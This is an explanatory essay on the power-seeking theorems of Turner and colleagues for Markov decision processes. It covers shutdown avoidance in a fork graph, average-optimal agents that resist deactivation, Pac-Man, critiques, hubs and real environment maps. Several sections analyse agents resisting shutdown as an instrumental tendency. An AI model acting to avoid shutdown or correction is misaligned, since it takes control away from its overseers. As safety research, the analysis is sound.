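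Finally, Proposition 6.9 doesn't determine whether an agent at Start should prefer the right room to shutting down at X, even though the room has many more options. An agent that chooses X stays there for every later step. An agent that goes right must first spend a step in R0, where it can't stay, so none of its six options is a copy of going to X. The single option at X can't contain a copy of the six on the right either.

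The claim itself fails here, not just the proof. Take the 28 goals that give −1 in two states and 0 elsewhere. Going right is optimal and shutting down is not for six of them, all of which make X a bad state. Shutting down is optimal and going right is not for seven: six in which R0 is bad but X is not, and one in which R1 and R2 are both bad. Shutdown wins seven to six in this orbit at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1, largely because going right requires one step in R0. That step matters less as the agent becomes more patient. If the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, the step doesn't count, and staying in X forever can be matched with staying in R1 forever.

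## What do patient agents do, and why would they avoid shutdown?

An agent with γ = 0 maximizes only the reward of the state it enters next, so at Start it compares the rewards of L0, R0 and X. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each move is optimal with probability 1/3, so the agent has no tendency to keep its options open.

An average-optimal policy maximises reward per step in the long run. When rewards are drawn from a uniform distribution, going right is optimal with a probability of about 0.47, compared with 0.29 for going left and 0.24 for shutting down. These probabilities differ from the earlier ones only because the agent is more patient, as the graph and the reward distribution are the same.

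### Only the loops count

Rewards earned over a finite number of steps do not affect an agent's long-run average reward. Even a reward of a million in R0 does not change the average for an average-optimal agent, because the agent passes through R0 once and never returns. The average depends only on the rewards in the states where the agent spends its time afterwards.

Turner and colleagues describe this with *recurrent state distributions*, which give the share of time a policy spends in each state in the long run. Formally, each is the limit of the visit distribution times 1 − γ as γ approaches 1. An agent at Start has eleven visit distributions but only six recurrent ones. It can end up always in X, L1, R1 or R2, or it can split its time equally between L1 and L2 or between R1 and R2. The split between R1 and R2 is dominated.

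None of the six involves L0 or R0, which is why the right room and X can be compared here.

Theorem 6.13 makes this general. Take two sets of recurrent state distributions that the agent can reach from its current state, and suppose that two conditions hold:

- The larger set contains a copy of the smaller one.
- The non-dominated distributions outside both sets use none of the states that the two sets use.

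Then, for most distributions of rewards, an average-optimal policy is at least as likely to end up in the larger set as in the smaller one. If the larger set also has a non-dominated member outside the copy, the reverse claim is false. Proposition 6.12 gives the matching conclusion for POWER at γ = 1.

The second condition fails if one compares only "always in L1" with "always in X". Each is a copy of the other, but alternating between L1 and L2 is a third option that also uses L1. Take the goal that gives 10 in L2, 9 in X and 0 elsewhere. Staying in X is best, since alternating averages only 5. If X and L1 swap rewards, staying in L1 gives 9, but alternating averages 9.5. Staying in L1 is therefore not optimal for the swapped goal, and in this orbit staying in X is optimal more often than staying in L1. The theorem does apply if one compares staying in X with both of the left room's distributions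 together.

### From loops to shutdown

Corollary 6.14 concerns a single state that loops back to itself. Suppose the agent can guarantee that it ends up in that state and stays there, and can do the same for at least one other state. Then, for most reward distributions, an average-optimal policy is at least as likely to end up elsewhere as in the given state. If there is a third such state, the reverse claim is false. The disjointness condition holds automatically because "elsewhere" includes every other recurrent state distribution.

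The agent may still enter the state. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that can idle in the centre of a room. The corollary implies that average-optimal robots tend not to idle forever on that exact spot, but they may drive across it any number of times. An agent can't leave a terminal state, however, so the only way to end up elsewhere is never to enter it. Average-optimal policies therefore tend to avoid any given terminal state, including shutdown if it is one.

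From this, Turner and colleagues conclude that average-optimal agents would generally stop people from deactivating them, "if physically possible". The conclusion depends heavily on the use of average reward, because a finite number of steps spent resisting doesn't lower the long-run average. Suppose that preventing shutdown takes 1,000 steps without reward, after which the agent gets 1 per step, while the shutdown state would give it 0.5 per step. An average-optimal agent would resist even if doing so took a billion steps. A discounting agent resists only if γ¹⁰⁰⁰ is greater than 0.5, which means γ must be above about 0.9993.

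### Pac-Man

Turner and colleagues apply the corollary to the video game Pac-Man, in which the player moves through a maze and dies on touching a ghost. They keep the game's rules but discard its score, so a reward function can assign any number to any screen. When a ghost catches Pac-Man, the game enters a terminal state that shows the final screen.

In the example, going left means immediate death, while the other directions give access to thousands of recurrent state distributions. Going left leads to only one of them, the game-over screen. By the corollary, average-optimal policies tend not to go left.

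This result is weaker than it sounds, because many of the thousands of alternatives are also game-over screens, which Pac-Man reaches later. Each final screen counts as a separate state. The argument shows that most goals favour avoiding this particular death, but some of those goals favour a different death later in the game.

The corollary also requires end states that the agent can reach with certainty. If a ghost always moved at random, Pac-Man might be unable to guarantee any particular final screen except the one next to him, and the corollary would not apply.

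### How large is the majority?

"Most" can mean exactly half, which would give little reason to worry about shutdown. Turner and colleagues ended their paper by asking whether an environment with a million suitable swaps creates stronger incentives than an environment with one. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that it does if the swaps lead to different goals.

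The earlier table of two doors has the same numbers as their simplified Pac-Man, where the first door is a ghost and the second leads to a cherry or an apple. More generally, suppose the agent can choose between death and k other end states, and take any goal for which death is strictly best. Swapping death's reward with that of each other end state produces k new goals, and survival is strictly best for all of them. No two swaps produce the same goal, even if they start from different ones, because the end state that now has the highest reward identifies the swap, and undoing it recovers the original goal. Every orbit therefore has at least k times as many goals that favour survival as goals that favour death.

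In the fork, an agent can choose L1, R1 or R2 instead of X. Ignoring ties, avoiding shutdown is therefore average-optimal for at least three times as many reward functions in every orbit as shutting down is. The 0.24 probability of shutdown under uniform rewards fits this bound. It is slightly below a quarter because the agent can also alternate between L1 and L2 in the left room.

The size of the majority depends on how many separate copies of the smaller set fit into the larger one. Having many swaps does not by itself guarantee a large majority. For example, one could swap X with R1, or swap X with R1 and also L0 with Start. Exchanging L0 with Start changes nothing that matters to an average-optimal agent, and the two swaps can turn different goals into the same one.

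In the blog post *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, Turner expresses the result as a share. If staying alive offers n times as many options as dying, then staying alive is optimal for at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in every orbit. With two ways of dying and 51 of living, the ways of living contain only 25 complete copies of the ways of dying, so the guaranteed share is 25/26. Turner conjectured that the bound should use the exact ratio, 51/2, which would raise it to 51/53. When all the options are end states, this follows from symmetry, since the highest reward is equally likely to land on any of the 53.

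Turner argued in a post that nearly every member of an orbit would make survival optimal in the real world, because there are trillions of things to do while alive and few when dead. This assumes that we can count the real world's options the way we count end states, which Thorstad disputes with his Dreamland example. Turner later added the same warning to this post as to his earlier one about the theorems.

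### Does this hold at every discount rate?

Proposition 6.9 works at every discount rate but doesn't cover shutdown in the fork. Theorem 6.13 covers shutdown but only for average reward.

| Comparison at Start | γ strictly between 0 and 1 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right or left | right is optimal for most reward functions | right room is at least as likely for most |
| Right or shutdown | fails in at least one orbit (6 to 7) | right room is at least as likely for most |
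| Left or shutdown | fails in at least one orbit (1 to 2) | left room is at least as likely for most |
| Shutdown or anything else | neither result applies | at least 3 to 1 against shutdown |

The earlier count of 6 to 7 covered the 28 goals that give a reward of −1 in two states. Under average reward, the same goals favour the right room over shutdown by 7 to 1, because the single step in R0 does not affect the average.

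Thorstad restates the result more strongly. He says that for most reward functions and "for any discount rate", going right is optimal at least as often as going left, and going left at least as often as shutting down. The comparison of right with left is correct, but the comparison of left with shutting down is false, and Turner and colleagues never proved it. Among the eight goals that give −1 in one state and 0 elsewhere, shutting down is optimal and going left is not in two cases, when the bad state is L0 or L1, and the reverse is true in only one, when the bad state is X.

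Thorstad reasons that shutdown's single option matches one of the options in the left room. This holds for an agent already in L1, but an agent at Start must first pass through L0. His restatement also covers only discount rates below 1, so it leaves out average reward, where the paper does prove that most goals avoid shutdown. He mentions in a footnote that he set Corollary 6.14 aside to keep the mathematics simple. The error does not help his case, since it makes the theorem he criticises look stronger than it is.

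His parallel claim about POWER does hold at every discount rate. POWER excludes the current state's reward, so an agent in L0 can collect L1's reward at every step included in the calculation.

A longer path makes the problem with optimality worse. Suppose that shutdown is one step away, while survival requires passing through ten states, the last of which leads to a thousand end states. Consider the goals that give −1 to one state and 0 to all others. At every γ strictly between 0 and 1, shutdown is strictly best for the ten goals that put the −1 on the path, while survival is strictly best only for the one that puts it on shutdown. For the remaining goals, the two are equally good. So no theorem can guarantee shutdown avoidance for most reward functions at every discount rate without restricting the graph.

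These examples depend on ties in the long-run average, which would almost never occur if rewards came from a continuous distribution. When a goal has a single best recurrent state distribution, every optimal policy ends up there once γ is close enough to 1, and how close depends on the goal. For example, if R1 gives a reward of 1, X gives 0.9 and everything else gives 0, going right beats shutting down only when γ is above 0.9.

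### When gaining POWER is a detour

Optimal agents do not necessarily seek POWER, even though POWER is an average of optimal values. Turner and colleagues show this with the small graph mentioned earlier, in which the action that leads to more POWER (3/4 against 2/3) is less likely to be optimal (1/3 against 2/3).

Turner's example of choosing between trade school and college has the same numbers if career rewards are uniformly distributed and the person is very patient. After trade school, the person can choose the best of three careers, compared with the best of two after college.

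POWER is a mean, so it takes account of how much each goal gains or loses. For the third of goals that rank the trade-school career highest, having access to it raises the reward by 1/4 per step on average, and a third of 1/4 is the gap between 3/4 and 2/3. For the other goals, trade school is only a delay, which loses almost no reward when γ is close to 1. Optimality probability counts a tiny loss as much as a large gain, so it favors skipping trade school, which is optimal for two thirds of goals.

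The disagreement is possible because the two routes share their end states. Suppose instead that two actions lead to recurrent state distributions with no states in common, and that the first action's set of distributions contains a copy of the second's. Turner and colleagues show that the first action then tends both to seek POWER and to be average-optimal. They expect such choices to be reasonably common where actions are irreversible.

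### One choice after another

Each of these results concerns one choice in one situation. In his post on the size of the majority, Turner argues that shutdown avoidance carries over from one situation to the next. If death is strictly worse than the best alternative for 99.99% of goals, then avoiding death should be optimal for those same goals in every situation. This holds only while the agent can still reach the better alternative. If two living end states are worth 10 and 0 and death is worth 5, an agent that can no longer reach the 10 will choose death.

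To count the goals for which a series of choices is optimal, we need to know which options the choices share. Suppose an average-optimal agent reaches a junction where it can exit to end state A or continue to a second junction. There it can exit to B or continue to a choice between C and D. If the four end states all have different rewards, continuing at the first junction is optimal for 3/4 of the goals in an orbit. Continuing at the second is also optimal for 2/3 of these, so continuing both times is optimal for half the goals in the orbit.

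If both exits lead to the same state, the agent can still reach every end state after passing the first junction, so going on there is optimal for every goal. At the second junction, going on is optimal for 2/3 of goals. Going on both times is therefore optimal for 2/3 of goals instead of 1/2, although each junction has as many exits as before.

The gap widens as junctions are added. Suppose there are ten junctions, each with one exit that switches a machine off, and after the last junction there are two end states in which the machine is still on. If "off" is the same state each time, the machine stays on for 2/3 of goals. If the state also records when the machine went off, there are ten different off states. Continuing is still optimal for a majority of the remaining goals at every junction, but the machine is on in only two of the twelve end states, so it takes one of the exits for 5/6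 of goals.

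## Do well-connected states attract optimal policies?

A state in an MDP can be well connected in different ways. It can have many exits (a high out-degree), lie on the routes between many pairs of other states, or eventually lead to many end states. A state with few exits can still be well connected in either of the other two senses. For example, a mountain pass has only two exits but carries all the traffic between two valleys. A *hub* is a state with far more exits than most.

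Numbers below without a named source are worked examples that follow from the definitions. Rewards in these examples are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, except in the examples about other distributions.

### Many exits

If moves are deterministic, a state with k exits has a POWER of k/(k + 1) as γ nears 0, which is 1/2 for one exit and 9/10 for nine. But an agent with γ this low is no more likely to enter the state with nine exits than the one with one exit, because it looks only one step ahead.

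Suppose Start has two moves. One leads to a crossroads with nine exits, each to a different end state, and the other leads to a lane with a single end state. The chance that entering the crossroads is optimal rises with patience:

| γ | Chance that the crossroads is optimal |
|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.543 |
| 0.5 | 0.776 |
| 0.9 | 0.896 |
| near 1 | 0.900 |

In the limit, the agent goes to the best of the ten end states, which it reaches through the crossroads nine times in ten.

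The tendency of optimal policies to favour well-connected states depends on the agent being unable to come back. If every state can reach every other, all states have the same POWER at γ = 1, because the agent can reach the best state from anywhere. An earlier version of the paper by Turner and colleagues includes a textbook grid of eleven cells, one of which represents shutdown, and the agent can stay in any of them. If rewards are independent and identically distributed, each cell has a 1/11 chance of being the one where a very patient agent settles, regardless of how many neighbours the cell has.

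Exits can matter to patient agents even when moves are reversible. In a version of the crossroads example where every end state leads back to Start and the agent can't stay anywhere, every state can reach every other, so all of them have equal POWER at γ = 1. But the agent has to choose a route again every three steps. On each round it collects the reward of the crossroads or the lane, and then the reward of one state beyond. The crossroads is average-optimal with a probability of 0.776, because the agent keeps using its exits.

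Distance can also cancel the advantage of having more end states. The earlier version of the POWER paper compares two states. The first leads directly to two end states. The second has a single exit, to a state where the agent can choose among three end states. The first has a POWER of 2/3 at every discount rate γ, while the second has 1/2 + γ/4 because the agent must wait one step before it has any choice. The second state therefore has more POWER only when γ is above 2/3, even though it always leads to more end states.

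Turner and colleagues give a general formula for such delays. If the agent must make ℓ forced moves before it reaches state h, its POWER at the beginning is

(1 − γ^ℓ) × (average reward) + γ^ℓ × POWER(h, γ).

With γ = 0.9, a state ten forced moves from a hub with 100 end states has a POWER of about 0.67, as does a state one move from two end states.

Another problem with counting exits is that the agent may not get to choose among them. Out-degree counts every state the agent could be in after one step, including those it reaches by chance. If the wind blows a balloon to one of 50 places whatever the pilot does, the balloon's current state has an out-degree of 50, but its POWER as γ nears 0 is 1/2, the same as with one exit. The earlier version of the paper proves that, for independent and identically distributed rewards, POWER is never below the average reward and equals it exactly when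 the agent has only one visit distribution, meaning it has no choice.

No simple count of connections can replace POWER. Turner and colleagues rejected two standard measures from network research. Degree centrality counts only a state's immediate connections. Closeness centrality measures how near the other states are, but not whether the agent can stay in them once it arrives.

### On the way to somewhere else

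The mountain pass is what researchers in reinforcement learning (the training of agents by reward) call a *bottleneck*. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of methods that break long tasks into parts, describes bottlenecks as small regions an agent must pass through to reach a larger and possibly more interesting region. Its examples include a doorway between two rooms and a key in a video game that unlocks the door to further levels.

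These researchers look for bottlenecks because reaching one is a useful skill to learn. Several of their methods come close to identifying states that are useful for many goals. McGovern and Barto (2001), as summarised in the overview, looked for states that appear on successful attempts at a task but not on failed ones. Stolle and Precup (2002) did not need to sort attempts this way. They set many destinations and looked for states that an agent visits repeatedly on the way to them. Menache and colleagues treated the state graph as a flow network and looked for the set of connections with the lowest total capacity that, if cut, would separate a start from a goal. Turner and colleagues cite this last work as earlier recognition that states useful for many goals matter for learning.

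Betweenness turns the idea into a number. For a state v, one takes every pair of other states s and t, and calculates the share of the shortest routes from s to t that pass through v. The sum of these shares is the betweenness:

B(v) = Σ σₛₜ(v) / σₛₜ,

where σₛₜ is the number of shortest routes from s to t and σₛₜ(v) is the number of those that go through v. Şimşek and Barto (2008), in *Skill characterization based on betweenness*, proposed it as a measure that captures and generalises the bottleneck idea.

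A point can have high betweenness with few connections. Bao, Kontou and Vogiatzis, in *Betweenness-Central Nodes Under Uncertainty*, use a graph with two groups of four points. Every point is connected to the others in its group, and one point in each group, its gateway, is also connected to a bridge between the groups. The bridge has only two connections, fewer than any other point, but it has the highest betweenness because every route from one group to the other crosses it.

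This graph becomes an MDP if the connections are moves in both directions and the agent may also stay where it is. The three kinds of state then compare as follows:

| | Bridge | Each gateway | Each ordinary state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-degree, including staying | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Pairs of other states whose shortest route crosses it | 16 | 15 | 0 |
| POWER as γ nears 0 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| POWER when γ is close to 1 | 0.9 − 0.30(1 − γ) | 0.9 − 0.35(1 − γ) | 0.9 − 0.60(1 − γ) |

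The last row is approximate. A very patient agent goes to the best of the nine states, whose reward averages 0.9, and loses a little reward in each state it crosses on the way. It has to cross at most one state from the bridge, but may have to cross three from an ordinary state.

The bridge therefore has the least POWER for an impatient agent and the most for a very patient one. But even at γ = 0.99, the bridge has only about 0.003 more POWER than an ordinary state, because all these moves are reversible and a bad position delays the agent by only a few steps.

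An optimal policy can pass through a state without settling there. Consider a very patient agent that starts in an ordinary state of the first group. It settles on the bridge only if the bridge has the highest reward of the nine states, which is true for 1/9 of goals. But it also crosses the bridge whenever the best state is in the second group, so it visits the bridge for 5/9 of goals. It visits any other ordinary state in the first group for only 1/9. Agents pass through a bottleneck more often when more of their possible goals lie beyond it, so the bridge's share would rise if the second group were larger.

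By contrast, Bao and his coauthors point out that a random walker on such a graph spends time at each point in proportion to its number of connections. In their graph without the option of staying, it spends 2/28 of its time at the bridge and 4/28 at each gateway. Degree thus predicts where a random walker spends its time, while betweenness is more informative about which points an agent with a destination passes through.

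Turner and colleagues describe an agent that would choose to wait at a well-connected state. It periodically receives a new task from a known distribution and has enough free time between tasks to go anywhere. It should spend that time moving to the state with the highest average optimal value, much as a taxi driver without a passenger might wait near a junction. In the graph with two groups, such an agent would wait at a gateway if it were very impatient and on the bridge if it were very patient. An agent that already knows its goal has no reason to wait at either.

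### One large branch or ten equal ones

If the agent can't leave an end state once it gets there, the average number of exits is a poor predictor of where patient agents go. Suppose Start has ten one-way branches that lead to 100 end states, with no overlap between branches. Each branch could have ten end states, or one hub branch could have 91 and the other nine could have one each. Both arrangements average ten end states per branch.

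| | Ten equal branches | One hub |
|---|---|---|
| End states per branch | 10 each | 91 in the hub, 1 in each other branch |
| Chance that a given branch is best | 10% each | 91% for the hub, 1% for each other branch |
| POWER after entering, γ near 1 | 0.91 each | 0.99 in the hub, 0.50 in the others |

For a very patient agent, the share of reward functions that make entering a branch optimal is proportional to the number of end states in that branch. By symmetry, these shares are the same in every orbit in which the end states all have different rewards.

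At Start, the agent has the same POWER of about 0.99 in both arrangements, because it can still reach all 100 end states. With ten equal branches, knowing that the agent is patient doesn't help predict which branch it will take, but with one hub, someone who knows the graph without knowing the goal can predict the first move correctly 91% of the time. Such tendencies come from unequal branches, and adding more end states to every branch would not create one.

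The hub's advantage also depends on its end states being hard to reach any other way. Suppose each of the nine small branches had an extra one-way path from its entrance to the hub. Entering a small branch would then keep 92 end states available, one more than entering the hub, and would give slightly more POWER. Yet going straight to the hub would still be optimal for about 83% of goals when γ is close to 1, because for most goals the small branch is an unnecessary stop, like trade school in Turner's example. The exceptions are goals whose best end state is in a small branch, or that give an entrance such a high reward that it is worth passing through first.

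### How much a hub is worth

How often a patient agent chooses the hub depends on how the rewards at the end states rank. The agent's gain from choosing the hub depends on the size of those rewards, especially on how common very large ones are (the *tail* of the reward distribution).

We can compare three reward distributions in the same crossroads with nine end states. Uniform rewards can't exceed 1. Exponential rewards have no upper limit, but large ones quickly become rare. Pareto rewards (here with exponent 2 and minimum 1) have a heavy tail, so a few draws are far larger than the rest.

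| Distribution | Mean | Average best of 9 | Best of 9 ÷ mean | Best of 100 ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 1.80 | 1.98 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 1 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 5.19 |
| Pareto, exponent 2 | 2 | 5.39 | 2.70 | 8.87 |

With all three distributions, a very patient agent prefers the crossroads to the lane for 90% of goals. But if a person must choose a road before learning the goal, and choosing the crossroads reduces the reward by a fixed amount at every later step, the largest reduction worth accepting depends on the distribution. It equals the average maximum of nine draws minus the average of one draw, which is 0.4 for uniform rewards, 1.8 for exponential rewards and 3.4 for Pareto rewards.

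These tolls exaggerate the effect of the heavy tail, because the average Pareto reward is four times the average uniform one, and multiplying all rewards by four doesn't change which policies are optimal. As a multiple of the mean, the best of nine Pareto draws is slightly lower than the best of nine exponential draws. The heavy tail makes a clear difference only when there are many more options. With 100 end states, the best is worth nearly nine times the mean under the Pareto distribution, about five times under the exponential and two under the uniform. Under the uniform distribution, the agent gains little from having 100 options instead of nine.

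A count of goals therefore can't show how much cost or risk an agent would accept to reach a hub. Two environments can have the same graph and the same 90% majority but very different incentives to pay for access. (Turner and colleagues define POWER for bounded rewards, so the exponential and Pareto figures are averages of the best available reward and not POWER in their strict sense.)

When agents discount future rewards, the distribution also affects the frequencies, because a reward at the entrance can outweigh a better one further away. Turner and colleagues proved in the earlier version that, for this reason, no criterion based on the graph alone can always determine which of two moves is more likely to be optimal.

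### When an agent prefers exits for their own sake

An optimal agent is indifferent between two equally good options, however many routes lead to each, but agents that follow other decision rules are not. *A Theoretical Connection Between Statistical Physics and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines a policy by summing over all the paths the agent could take, with more weight on those that earn more reward. A parameter β sets how strongly reward affects the weight.

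Its worked example is a small tree. The first action leads towards two end states that are worth 1 each, the second towards one end state worth 1, and the third towards one worth 0. For an agent that cares only about maximising reward, the first two actions are equally good. The path-weighing policy chooses the first action with probability

2e^β / (3e^β + 1).

When β is very large, the policy chooses the first action with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3. When β is 0, reward has no effect, and the policy chooses the first action with probability 1/2 and each of the others with probability 1/4. It favours the branch with more paths even though the goal is fixed and the extra path brings no extra reward. A tendency to enter hubs can therefore come from the decision rule, without averaging over goals.

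A short forum post suggests that ordinary planning algorithms might also favour hubs before they finish. It starts from the claim that states such as having great wealth or social capital are heavy-tailed, and models them as states with very many exits. The out-degrees in the model follow a *power law*, meaning that the number of states with k exits is proportional to a negative power of k, so most states have few exits and a handful have very many.

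The experiment used policy iteration, a standard way to find an optimal policy. The algorithm starts with some policy, calculates the value of every state under it, and then chooses the action in each state that looks best given those values. It repeats these steps until the policy stops changing. The author measured power-seeking by the correlation between a state's value and its out-degree, and plotted it over five runs. The correlation was often higher partway through a run than for the final, optimal policy.

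A plausible explanation is that having many exits helps most in the first round of policy improvement. If the starting policy is random, that round selects the best-looking exit from each state, so a state with nine exits has a large advantage over a state with one. In later rounds, the values of states with few exits also reflect which of their neighbours lead somewhere good. If the graph is well connected and the agent is patient, much of the early advantage should disappear.

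Five runs are far too few to show how general the pattern is, and some details of the set-up are only in the post's code. The measure is also indirect, because a hub can have a high value even if the policy never leads there, for instance when no path from the starting state reaches it. A correlation can also be strong when the differences in value are too small to matter.

The author's larger conjecture was that, beyond some power-law exponent, an algorithm that updates states one at a time would find and keep a power-seeking policy before it reached the optimal one. The experiment doesn't test this, since a test would require many runs at different exponents. Under the usual convention, a larger exponent makes hubs rarer, so the conjecture would predict the effect where one would least expect it. The author may have been using the opposite convention.

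The post also suggests that the effect might vanish if states with many exits tend to have few entrances, because the difficulty of reaching these hubs may cancel their benefit. The number of rewarding states matters too. When there are very few, an algorithm may find one of many hubs more easily than it finds the goal. When there are many, or when they lead into one another, it is likely to find rewards directly and needs hubs less.

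### Random graphs

One can also ask what holds for most graphs, rather than study one graph at a time. In a comment on TurnTrout's post about trade school, Vanessa Kosoy proposed drawing a directed graph at random from some reasonable distribution and calling a state powerful if it has paths to most other states. She claimed that, with high probability, such a state would still have plenty of routes after the graph lost a few arrows. Gaining power would then be a safer strategy than heading straight for a goal when the agent's model of the world is slightly wrong or circumstances change.

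Kosoy's argument gives a reason to seek power that is missing from the theorems about optimal policies. Those theorems assume that the agent knows the graph exactly, so it gains nothing from a spare route. The argument also works for an agent with a single fixed goal, because the uncertainty is about the environment.

She did not specify what a reasonable distribution would be, and the claim depends on it. In a very large graph where every possible arrow is equally likely and states have two exits on average, about 80% of the states can reach about 80% of the graph, so most states count as powerful. But 27% of these powerful states have only one exit, and losing it would cut them off from every other state. If states have ten exits on average, fewer than one powerful state in 2,000 has only one exit. This makes the claim much more convincing for dense graphs than for sparse ones. But in dense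 graphs nearly every state is powerful by this definition, so an agent has little need to seek out a powerful one.

In the same thread, Turner distinguished between farsightedness, in the sense of a high discount rate, and the number of steps ahead an agent can plan. He agreed that gaining power is a good heuristic for an agent that can plan only a limited number of steps, since it can't yet tell which options beyond that limit it will want.

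Later research often uses random MDPs, but mainly to test algorithms. *Functional Acceleration for Policy Mirror Descent* (2024) describes the standard recipe, known as Garnet. The experimenter chooses the number of states, the number of actions and a branching factor b. For each action in each state, the generator picks b possible next states at random and divides the probability among them using random cut points between 0 and 1. Each state then gets a uniformly distributed reward. The paper calls the resulting MDPs "abstract, yet representative of the kind of MDP encountered in practice". *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) also tests its algorithms on Garnet problems, and notes that their transitions are typically sparse, meaning each action can lead to only a few states.

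Garnet problems are poorly suited to questions about hubs because every action has the same branching factor, b. With 100 states, four actions and b = 5, states have about 18.5 exits on average and can't have more than 20, so none resembles the hub with 91 end states. The number of states with an arrow into a given state varies more, but it is rarely above 30.

The agent picks one of the four actions, and chance then picks one of the five next states. Raising the branching factor b therefore adds exits to every state but also makes each action's result less predictable, so an impatient agent loses POWER as out-degree rises. Testing whether hubs attract agents would require a generator that varies the number of distinct actions from state to state while keeping the average fixed, and that controls how many entrances the hubs have and whether the agent can return from them.

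## What shape do real environments have?

A random graph's shape depends on its generator, so finding out which shapes are common in practice requires mapping actual environments. Such maps could test four claims behind the arguments about power-seeking: agents often face choices they can't undo, the options that follow one choice exactly match some of those that follow the alternative, a few states have far more outgoing transitions than the rest, and many end states can be reached only through a few earlier states.

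Turner and colleagues give reasons for the first two claims but no counts. They argue, for example, that many reinforcement learning environments are spatially regular. If a robot can move freely among three similar rooms, its possible long-run behaviors divide into three matching sets, one for each room. Nobody appears to have counted irreversible forks or matching sets across a range of environments. But researchers in several fields have mapped state graphs for other purposes, and some of their results bear on the four claims.

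### One-way moves

A broad survey of dead ends comes from automated planning, in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a given goal. Hoffmann (2011), in *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works*, examined 30 standard test domains. A domain is a family of problems, such as trucks delivering packages or a robot arm stacking blocks. Hoffmann sorted the domains into four classes:

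- *Undirected*: the agent can reverse every move in one step.
- *Harmless*: the agent can't directly reverse some moves, but the goal always stays within reach.
- *Recognised dead ends*: the goal can become unreachable, but a simplified calculation always detects this.
- *Unrecognised dead ends*: the goal can become unreachable without the calculation detecting it.

(The calculation pretends that actions never make anything false, so a truck that drives away also remains where it was.)

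Ten domains are undirected, so they contain no irreversible forks. Six can have unrecognised dead ends, and the other 14 lie in between.

Hoffmann defines a dead end relative to the problem's single goal, whereas POWER averages over many goals. In his domain about changing flat tyres, the agent can undo every action except inflating a wheel. Inflating a wheel never makes the problem's goal unreachable, but an agent that wanted the wheel flat could no longer have that. A harmless graph can therefore contain irreversible forks, although it contains none if the agent can always get back by a longer route.

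Hoffmann also classed each domain by its worst case. In one elevator domain, dead ends arise only if the problem adds constraints, such as limits on the direction of travel or on access to certain floors. People wrote these domains to test planning programs, so the share that is undirected is weak evidence of how often agents elsewhere face irreversible choices.

Research on how hard MDPs are to learn uses a related measure, the *diameter*. This is the expected number of steps an agent needs, taking the best route, to get between the two states that are furthest apart. *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (Conserva and Rauber, 2022) reviews such measures and describes three standard classes of MDP. In all three, the agent always ends up in the same region, where it can get from any state to any other. A very patient agent therefore has the same POWER in every state. The fork belongs to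 none of these classes, because an agent can end up in the left room, the right room or X. So the standard classes leave out the environments where irreversible choices matter most to a patient agent.

A finite diameter limits how far two states can differ in POWER. If an agent can get from one state to another in d steps with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the second state has at most 1 − γᵈ more POWER than the first. *God numbers for Graphs, Games and Groups* (2026) lists the diameters of several sliding puzzles, in which a player moves tiles around a frame with one gap. The diameter is 31 with eight tiles and 80 with fifteen. The larger puzzle has about ten trillion reachable positions, yet at γ = 0.999 no two of them can differ in POWER by more than 0.08.

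Learning agents usually have no model of their environment, so some methods estimate reversibility from experience. *Learning to Undo* (2025) describes a method that stores the last K transitions and keeps a running estimate of how reversible each action is in each state. An action can look irreversible because undoing it takes more than K transitions, or because the agent could have undone it but didn't. The estimate may be good enough to help an agent avoid trouble, but it doesn't give a count of irreversible forks.

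### Puzzles that look the same from every state

Puzzles offer the clearest cases of environments where the options in one state are exact copies of those in another. *Analysis of the picture cube puzzle* (2012) studies a puzzle made of cubes with parts of pictures on their faces. With six cubes in a 3 × 2 block, the puzzle has 47,775,744 reachable states, and a player can solve it from any of them in at most 14 moves. Ten moves lead out of each state. The state graph is a *Cayley graph*, which looks the same from every state, so any set of options available in one state has a copy in every other.

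If rewards are independent and identically distributed, all 47,775,744 states in such a graph have the same POWER at every discount rate.

High out-degree doesn't create an advantage here either. *Planning Optimal Paths for Multiple Robots on Graphs* (2012) includes a puzzle in which nine robots fill a 3 × 3 grid and move by rotating around closed loops. Each of the 13 loops can rotate in two directions, so the robots have 26 possible moves in each of the 362,880 states. With 25 robots on a 5 × 5 grid, there are more than 10,000 possible moves, but the number is the same in every state, and the robots can get from any arrangement to any other.

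### Video games, state by state

Researchers also have full maps of some environments used to train AI systems. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) introduces BRIDGE, a dataset of 155 deterministic MDPs: 67 from Atari games, 55 from levels of Procgen (a collection of games with randomly generated levels) and 33 from MiniGrid (small grid worlds with rooms, keys and doors). The program that built the dataset tried every action in every state it could reach and recorded the result. It then merged states that had the same screen, rewards and next states.

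The maps cover only short stretches of play. In most Atari games, the agent acts twice a second, and the episode ends when it loses a life or after a fixed number of steps, between 10 and 200. Even so, the map for ten seconds of Ms. Pac-Man has 1.85 million states.

BRIDGE can't reveal a heavy tail of out-degrees, because its games offer between 3 and 18 actions and moves are deterministic, so no state can have more than 18 exits.

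The number of actions also overstates how many real choices an agent has. Pong has 255 states within 20 steps, about 2,000 within 30, 16,000 within 40 and 125,000 within 50. Every ten additional steps multiply the number of states by about eight, although the six available actions allow 60 million different sequences of ten. Different sequences very often lead to the same state, partly because several of the actions do the same thing.

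The games contain irreversible forks, since losing a life ends the episode, but mistakes aren't always fatal. Some earlier theory assumed that every run through an MDP is either optimal or ends early in a terminal state. Laidlaw and colleagues found that this doesn't really hold in any of their environments.

The same tables could help test for exact copies. Three easy levels of Procgen's maze game have 244, 655 and 1,460 states within 30 steps. If an agent had to choose between the smallest and the largest, the options in the larger maze might contain a copy of those in the smaller one, but a generator that places walls at random doesn't guarantee this.

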